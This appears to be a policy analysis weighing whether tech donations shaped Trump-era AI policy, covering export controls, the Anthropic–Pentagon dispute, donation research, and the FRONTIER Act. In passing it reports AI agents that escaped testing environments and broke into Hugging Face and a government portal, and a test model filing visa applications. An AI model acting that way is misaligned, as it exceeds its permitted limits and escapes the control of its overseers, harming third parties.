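Critics who say donations explain the policy could mean that a donor gave money and an official made a decision in return. Gregorio Casar came close to alleging this when he wrote that Trump "took millions from AI billionaires". A message about the bargain or a witness to it would be proof. Without either, critics would need to show that a decision changed after a gift and that no other motive explains the change.

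The claim could be about access, meaning that donors get a hearing that other people don't. To test this, researchers would need call records, visitor logs or guest lists, and a comparison with similar people who gave nothing. Some of this evidence exists. MAGA Inc. held dinners with Trump at $1 million or more a seat, and David Sacks could phone the president on the morning of a signing, although Sacks was a former senior official as well as a donor.

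A president can also appoint people who share an industry's outlook. A venture capitalist, for example, may believe that rules slow down start-ups without being paid to believe it. The evidence of such appointees' influence would be what they argued for inside the government and whether policy changed when they arrived or left.

Trump may instead have agreed with the industry before anyone in it gave him money. In that case the donations were a response to his policy, which is roughly how Greg Brockman explained his gift. Decisions and statements that predate the donations would support this explanation.

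More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions. If donors were buying policy decisions, they should have done better than rivals who gave nothing. If Trump and his appointees simply disliked AI regulation, the whole industry should have benefited, including Anthropic, whose executives do not appear among MAGA Inc.'s known donors.

### The campaign against state AI laws

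The administration's push for federal pre-emption of state AI laws is the policy that best fits the critics' view. Leading the Future, which Brockman and several OpenAI investors fund, opposes state regulation of AI and wants a national framework instead, according to the California broadcaster KION. The administration has pursued the same goal since 2025.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. In *Money in Politics Roundup*, a Brennan Center for Justice article, Massoglia (2025) compared the fight over the ban with Sam Altman's donations. A month before the 2024 election, Altman gave $3,300, then the legal maximum, to each of the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, who became important in the fight. In 2025 he gave the maximum to Thom Tillis, the only senator who did not vote to remove the ban.

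The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Cruz and Blackburn both ended up voting against what much of the industry wanted. This weakens the suggestion that Altman's money was effective. Altman also reportedly hosted a fundraiser for Mark Warner, a Democrat who had introduced bills to regulate AI and who later signed the senators' letter of August 2026.

When Congress refused, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, with Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick beside him. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to, and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with those laws.

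The White House then asked Congress, in its *National Policy Framework* of March 2026, to pass a federal law overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their power to decide where data centres go, and control over their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, or penalise a developer when somebody else used its model to break the law.

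The limit on regulating development is the most relevant to the July incidents, because they happened during development. Under these recommendations, no state could require a company to contain the agents it was testing, and Congress would not create a new agency to do so. The protection from penalties is narrower. It covers crimes that outsiders commit using a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

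Companies did not get everything they wanted. The White House also asked for age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, and for measures to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills. Massoglia reported that Google had called for exemptions to train models on copyrighted material. The White House agreed that such training is lawful but told Congress to leave the question to the courts.

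The campaign has also had limited success. By June 2026 there was no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money under the December order, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies.

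Private pressure seems to have worked better. In Utah, a bill modelled on laws in California and New York stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The California and New York laws require developers of large models to plan against catastrophes, including large-scale hacks. The White House was resisting state rules on a closely related danger a few months before the break-ins became public.

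Massoglia argues that the industry's spending was "already paying dividends" by October 2025. She cites Trump's repeal of Biden's AI rules on Inauguration Day and the AI Action Plan, much of which she says echoes lobbyists' talking points. This similarity shows that the administration and the lobbyists agreed, but not why. The Brockmans gave their $25 million to MAGA Inc. in September 2025, after Trump had repealed the Biden rules and the Senate had rejected the ban on state laws. Their gift may have encouraged the December order, but it cannot have set the administration's direction. Elon Musk's 2024 spending came before these decisions, so the timing does not rule out his influence.

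Sacks is easier to connect to the policy because he helped shape the December order. His role supports the explanation based on shared outlook. Nearly every AI company stood to gain from pre-emption, whether or not its executives had donated, so the campaign for it offers little evidence about whether donations were traded for policy.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Lutnick's 12 June 2026 letter to Anthropic is much harder to explain as a favour to the industry. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, so Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

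The department stretched its powers to do this. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from the model's code or trained weights, as a controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

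Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) contrasts the letter with the administration's earlier policy. In May 2025, the same department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule on AI exports, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

Amazon reportedly prompted the letter by warning officials that a user could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and later one of the companies offering GPT-5.6, so it had commercial interests on both sides. The episode shows that a large technology company could get a quick response from the government, although in this case its access led to a restriction.

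On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the controls to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. He withdrew the licence requirement entirely in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (2026), Anthropic had by then agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with officials on procedures, and make Fable 5 block more requests related to hacking. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of American organisations.

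### The request to delay GPT-5.6

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came from two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the science and technology office that Michael Kratsios directs. Kratsios, the only person on Reuters' list of industry appointees who was still in government, was therefore helping to restrain OpenAI.

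Quartz (2026) reported that Altman wrote to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, starting with 20 partners. OpenAI described the process more mildly, saying that it shared names and officials gave feedback. It called the arrangement voluntary and said it should not become the "long-term default". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below the "critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The government was therefore asking for more caution than the company's policy required.

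The restrictions ended around 8 July. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI did not need permission, so this was not a "green light". OpenAI released the model the next day. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The Brockmans' $25 million did not keep the government away from OpenAI's products, if that was its purpose. A critic could reply that the money instead bought OpenAI a friendly negotiation, while Anthropic got a legal order. To judge that claim, we need to know why the administration was already fighting with Anthropic.

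### The quarrel over military uses

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violated basic rights. Talks failed at the end of February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to remove the company's technology within six months.

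OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified systems that same day. In an internal memo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave his explanation for the break. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), citing The Information, quotes him as writing that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump", while OpenAI and Brockman had "donated a lot". His other reasons were that Anthropic had not praised Trump, had supported regulation, had been frank about issues such as job losses, and had refused to give up the two exceptions.

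Amodei's post contains the most direct accusation about donations from anyone inside the industry, but it is weak evidence. He was guessing at other people's motives and did not describe a conversation in which an official mentioned money. He wrote it within hours of losing the government's business to a rival, and Anthropic announced his apology after it leaked. The four other reasons on his list did not concern donations, and any one of them could have been enough.

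Anthropic sued, and two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Hegseth had issued designations against the company under two laws, so its challenges went to different judges. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the Pentagon's continuing efforts to work with Anthropic inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

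A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

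Neither ruling was about donations. Lin, whose ruling was the worse of the two for the government, found that officials had punished a company for what it said.

### Was Anthropic treated worse than OpenAI?

Defenders of the administration can cite the June restrictions as proof that it did not serve the industry, but critics can reply that it treated the company outside Trump's circle most harshly. Its treatment of the companies mostly supports the critics up to the break-ins, but not afterward.

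| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Military terms | Refused two uses | Accepted "all lawful purposes", then added limits on surveillance |
| Result | Supply chain risk designation | Contract for classified systems |
| Restriction in June | Legal order covering models already released | Request made before release |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | 20 partners |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | About two weeks |
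| Federal penalty announced by 6 August for the July break-ins | None | None |

Some of the difference in how the administration treated Anthropic and OpenAI has ordinary causes. Anthropic turned down a contract term that OpenAI accepted. Fable 5 was already on sale when Amazon reported the weakness, so officials could not ask for a slow launch as they did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which gave it a strong reason to agree before the government resorted to a legal order.

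Other parts are harder to explain that way. Within days OpenAI rewrote its military contract to forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, which is close to one of the exceptions Anthropic had asked for. The terms were not identical, because lawyers told the Financial Times that words such as "deliberate" left room for incidental surveillance. But Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had nearly accepted Anthropic's terms too, objecting only to a phrase about analysing data bought in bulk. If he was right, the two companies' positions differed less than the administration's treatment of them.

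The designation was also a severe response to a failed negotiation. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in court that a government that distrusts a product can simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that officials had to act fast and feared "new red lines" from an increasingly hostile supplier, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI and a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and Apple opposed the designation, which weakens the claim that the administration was punishing Anthropic to please the rest of the industry.

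Both companies' leaders have donated to Democrats, so those donations do not distinguish them. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reports that Amodei gave $5,000 to support Joe Biden in 2020, while Altman gave six-figure sums, according to Massoglia. Altman then gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and praised him in public, and Trump seems to have forgiven the earlier donations and rewarded the change. The Examiner also reports that Amodei later gave $1 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation, so Anthropic's leaders now spend money on politics too, but on the other side of the argument.

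Loyalty therefore explains the quarrel better than money does, though a large donation is one way to show loyalty. The administration was also not entirely aligned on Anthropic, according to Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. On 3 September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the company's blacklisting despite comments by Lutnick.

The break-ins test the favouritism theory more directly. If officials had gone easy on OpenAI because of its donors, they had an opportunity to be harsh with Anthropic, which disclosed three intrusions of its own nine days later. They were already in court against Anthropic and had pulled its models from the market only weeks before, yet they announced no penalty for either company. That looks more like the lack of a policy on testing accidents than favouritism toward OpenAI.

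### Other explanations

Competition with China explains more of the administration's record than any other single motive. An administration focused on that competition would keep rules light at home so that American companies stay ahead. It would also try to stop powerful hacking tools from reaching foreign intelligence services, which was one of the stated reasons for the June letter. Trump told reporters in July that whoever "wins with AI" would win overall and that the technology was bigger than the internet ever was, Mitchell reported.

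Competition with China does not fully explain the policy. Cutting a leading American laboratory off from military work does not obviously help the United States compete, and neither does withdrawing its products from customers in allied countries. Competition also does not explain why officials announced no rules for isolating and monitoring AI agents during tests, since such rules would cause far less delay than a ban or a licence. Donors also use the China argument, and a president may accept it partly because people he likes make it, so sincere belief and successful lobbying can be hard to distinguish from outside.

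General hostility to regulation explains the repeal of Biden's rules, the push for pre-emption and the advice against a new regulator, but not the June interventions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the government had been running an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" regime. Trump's officials seem to object more to published rules that bind everyone, including themselves, than to telling companies what to do.

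Economic growth may also explain the policy. Levy reported Trump's argument that letting states complicate the rules is too risky when the industry is spending trillions of dollars and driving the economy. Any president would hesitate to upset an industry of that size before an election, even if its executives had donated nothing. Comparing AI with industries that donate as much but matter less to the economy, or that matter as much but donate less, would help separate the influence of donations from that of growth. Nobody appears to have done this for Trump's second term.

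### What research on political money has found

Political scientists have struggled for decades to show that donations change what politicians do, because donors usually give to people who already agree with them. If a senator votes the way a donor likes, the donation may have caused the vote, or the donor may have given because they expected that vote. Brockman's gift is hard to interpret for the same reason.

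Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and picked one at random from each set. That office received an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the other two received an otherwise identical email calling them "local constituents".

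Offices that knew they were meeting donors sent more senior people. A member of Congress or a chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases for donors and 2.4% for constituents, and the shares for all senior staff were 18.8% and 5.5%. These percentages are based on small numbers. The first comparison is between 8 of 64 offices and 3 of 127, although a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. About half the offices in each group agreed to a meeting, so donors did not get more meetings overall.

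The experiment supports the claim about access but provides very little evidence about decisions. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Kalla and Broockman warn that nine is too few to show whether access changed anything.

Access may also depend on whom a donor approaches. In a field experiment, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five American states and found no evidence that donors had better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). However, city officials are legally required to answer records requests, while politicians can choose whom to meet.

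Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether companies gain value when candidates they fund win. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they describe data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades. They examined very close races in which a company had given to one candidate and not the other. Luck largely decides such races, so the companies that backed narrow winners should otherwise resemble those that backed narrow losers. If politicians repay donors, share prices should rise more at the companies that backed winners, but they did not. A second method, which used changes in betting odds during Senate campaigns, gave nearly identical results.

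The researchers could rule out an average gain above 0.3% of a company's value from having one more friendly official in office. For a very large company, a gain within that limit could still be worth billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic both expected to be worth more than $1 trillion when they listed their shares, and 0.3% of $1 trillion is $3 billion, or 120 times the $25 million the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. A null result for the average company therefore doesn't show that such a gift would be a bad investment for somebody with a large stake in OpenAI.

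A newer study is more relevant to the present dispute because it concerns Trump's first administration. When Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, companies could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) analysed about 7,000 of these applications, of which officials approved 14.6%. They compared the results with donations the companies' political committees made in the 2016 election.

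An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) in donations to Republicans was associated with a 3.9-percentage-point higher chance of approval, while the same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a 3.4-point lower chance. Companies that hired lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration at some point were also more likely to be approved. The researchers interpret the lower chance for companies that backed Democrats as a sign of reward and punishment, because better information about a company's needs would not explain it.

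The companies in the study chose whether to donate, so those that gave to Republicans may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure, even though they accounted for state, industry and jobs. Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so politics was only one factor. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers say their findings are specific to a single administration. That limitation matters less for Trump's AI policy because the administration they studied was also Trump's.

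### From Congress to a president with a super PAC

The congressional studies examined donations unlike the $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. Many of the corporate donations that Fowler and his colleagues studied were small, and each went to one politician among hundreds. A president can sign an order, cancel a ceremony or approve an export letter, so his goodwill should be worth more to a company than that of a single member of Congress, who can rarely change policy for it.

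The effect could also be weaker. Trump cannot run again, which makes campaign money less useful to him than to a legislator facing re-election, although he has said that he controls MAGA Inc.'s funds and used them to help Republicans in Congress. A president also faces much closer scrutiny than an ordinary representative. Kalla and Broockman's result concerns an unknown group asking for half an hour with an official, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google and Nvidia could probably get a meeting with any president, so a donation might add little to their access. It might matter more for an investor whose company is less well known.

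The tariff study applies best to AI policy, because officials working for Trump made the decisions one company at a time. Fotak and colleagues also checked a similar programme of exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs and found no link between donations and approvals. An inspector general oversaw that programme, while the programme for Chinese goods had no effective outside oversight.

The contrast suggests that oversight can limit the effect of money. It doesn't prove this, because the Commerce Department ran the metals programme and the US Trade Representative ran the one for Chinese goods. The White House's voluntary reviews of AI models look more like the programme without oversight. Officials decide case by case which models to examine, using a secret test and an unpublished procedure. Fotak and colleagues could detect favouritism because they could see who had applied and who had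 succeeded, but the public has no such list for AI models.

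## Did the criticism change anything?

Between August and early December 2026, the administration set up a task force, obtained a voluntary pledge from AI executives and began planning a system for reporting incidents. It did not impose binding rules on how companies test their models. Most of these steps followed warnings from people inside the AI companies and further incidents, and little evidence links them to the complaints about donors and appointments.

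### The week of the criticism

On 7 August, the day after Reuters published the criticism, the political news site Punchbowl News ran an interview in which Trump said that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business". Rozen (2026), in *Trump says Congress wants to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*, described a widening debate over an industry that had largely operated without new federal rules. PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026) discussed the remark alongside complaints from Steve Bannon and Ron Wyden, and concluded that the remark aligned the White House more clearly with deregulation.

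Trump may have given the interview before the Reuters article appeared, so he wasn't necessarily answering his critics. But his position had hardly changed since his Oval Office remarks in July.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, proposed guidelines for evaluating AI systems on the same day and asked for public comments. The guidelines are for organisations that want to "measure the impact of their AI systems", according to the Reuters report that Asharq Al-Awsat published as *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’*. Ike Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington non-profit, called them a first step towards standardising how the government evaluates AI for itself and its contractors.

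Guidelines of this kind don't bind companies, although they could come to matter to those that sell to the government. Their timing rules out the criticism as a cause, because agencies can't draft technical guidelines that quickly. Even the break-ins are an unlikely cause, since OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack only 17 days earlier.

### The FRONTIER Act

Rozen also mentioned a stalled bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. That description fits the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July, joined by Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam.

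The bill would apply to any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company's duties would increase with its size, measured by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers, and companies in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

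| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
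| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

The outside assessors are called independent verification organisations. The Commerce Department would license them and set standards for their skill and independence, but each developer would choose its own assessor, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. An assessor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, which is a familiar problem in auditing. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this, as they would have Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the AI industry.

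An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. A company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

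These powers would cover the gap in Executive Order 14409. The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to publish a framework for its internal use of models like the prototype, and an auditor would have checked whether OpenAI followed it.

The bill might still not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The sponsors define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and the attack was far below that threshold. "Loss of control", which seems to describe what happened, counts separately as a critical safety incident, but the summary doesn't define the phrase. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only "outside a designed evaluation", and the July break-ins all began inside evaluations.

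Bannon, Amy Kremer and the other signers of the Humans First letter had wanted models to need official approval before release, but the bill would not require it. An assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could release a dangerous model if it was useful enough.

The bill would also restrain the administration by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That partly answers the five Democratic senators who had complained about arbitrary intervention in August, although officials could presumably still invoke other grounds, such as export control.

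The August critics could not have inspired the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a discussion draft on 4 June, before the public knew of any break-ins. The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is time-stamped the morning of 22 July, less than a day after OpenAI's admission. The incidents gave the sponsors an argument for a bill they had already written. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin said a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

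### Why Congress did not act in September

The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. House committees had approved 11 of them over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

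*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development, though unlikely to do so quickly. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models. They wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do.

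*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) pointed to a second cause, the public warnings by current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI that their own products might threaten human survival. Several new cross-party efforts began in the week after those warnings, which also revived interest in older proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and a bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. The pressure on Congress in September therefore came partly from inside the industry that critics accused of buying leniency.

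The FRONTIER Act faced mostly familiar obstacles. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors were targeting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Many Democrats and some conservatives objected. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, had called the pre-emption in the June draft a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and Roll Call still gave that figure in September, but the summary of the introduced bill includes no expiry date.

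Senate Republican leader John Thune was working on a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He then let the House leave for a six-week recess that lasted until after the elections.

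Donations could explain Johnson's deference to the companies, as critics argued, but so could a Republican Speaker's general dislike of regulation and his loyalty to a president who opposed new rules.

### From "hoax" to task force

Trump made his strongest statement against regulation in a social media post on 14 September. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and compared it to his two impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. He wrote that China's president had just promised not to stand in AI's way, and that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history.

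Trump wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Republican Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but still thought regulation should start with the industry.

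Three weeks later, Trump created a task force on the subject. Preparations for the meeting that preceded it had begun almost immediately after the "hoax" post, so the task force may be less of a reversal than it looks. On 15 September Johnson told reporters that he and Trump "are summoning" AI leaders to the White House. At the end of the month the executives met Trump and signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding". The accord would effectively have the companies police themselves, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

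On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred new term for AI. He told it to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. He also told it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators, as well as AI companies.

The mention of religious organisations comes closest to a concession to the conservative critics. Many signers of the Humans First letter were church leaders, and Trump's advisers knew how much he depended on religious voters a month before the midterms. But this motive is only a guess, and neither Fortune nor The Next Web quoted an official who credited Bannon, Kremer or anyone else with the idea.

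Further incidents are a stronger explanation. In September the public learned of more cases involving OpenAI's agents, including the intrusion into the Australian government portal. In mid-October, the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". That wording closely matches complaints about how OpenAI had handled its incidents and is unrelated to donations.

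### Who sits on the Super Intelligence Force

Trump named four people to lead the task force. The chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

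Two of the four came from the technology industry. Michael had been an executive at Uber, and Kupor had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Reuters had not listed either man among Trump's industry appointees in August. Critics of the appointments would have had more to object to in October, because Kupor, a former partner at a major donor's firm, now had a formal role in AI policy.

We can't predict what officials will do from their background in technology, though. In the spring, Michael was among the officials who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Anthropic's Mythos. An administration that only wanted to please the industry would also probably not have chosen a task force led by the head of the intelligence agencies.

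The group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, would run a working group on the executives' accord. Michael would build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first case before the group involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

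Michael's reporting system is the most substantial change since August, because it could shorten the long delays before companies disclose incidents. But as Stan described it, companies would warn the government, so the public might learn no more than before. It also isn't clear what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident.

The task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering threats to computer systems and infrastructure, biological threats, and "model control and accountability". If these advisers are the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the report could be well informed, but most of its authors would be technology executives and investors with a direct financial interest in the conclusions.

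According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington and that the task force was focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. This approach is consistent with what Trump wrote in his September post, that the government already had enough power. Trump had changed his mind about whether the subject deserved attention, or at least about how to talk about it, but not about whether Congress should legislate.

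His remarks in November fit the same pattern. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if guardrails means voluntary promises and existing law. The softer tone wasn't entirely new either, since he had told a reporter in July that he was "looking at controls".

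The 120 days run until 12 February 2027, so it is too early to say that the task force has failed to produce rules. But its leaders have given little sign that they want any.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

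Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act on two important points. It would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to license them. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary block a model first and the company challenge the order afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the government would first have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court. In an emergency, officials might need weeks to prepare that case while the model remained in use.

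Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved after the Commerce Department's letter in June. But it had previously called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and its new proposal would make that power harder to use.

Critics also objected that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the text. This is one of the few cases in this period where somebody changed course after identifiable criticism, but the critics were safety advocates objecting to a company's draft, not to Trump's ties to the industry.

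The episode also shows that a company can have influence without being friends with the president. Anthropic had spent months fighting the administration in court but could still present a draft law to legislators.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May are likely to matter more to the question of foreseeability than the unknown software flaw.

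The suit was a response to the attack itself. Alabama's Republican attorney general had already opened an investigation of OpenAI, so state officials in both parties were acting where federal officials had not. Federal inaction may have encouraged them, but a state could have sued over an incident this serious under any president.

California's case also shows why the dispute over pre-emption matters. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws, so suits for negligence or unfair business practices would probably still be possible. But states could not add their own requirements for audits or incident reports, the kind of rule most likely to reveal a problem before anyone has a reason to sue.

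### The midterm elections and oversight in 2027

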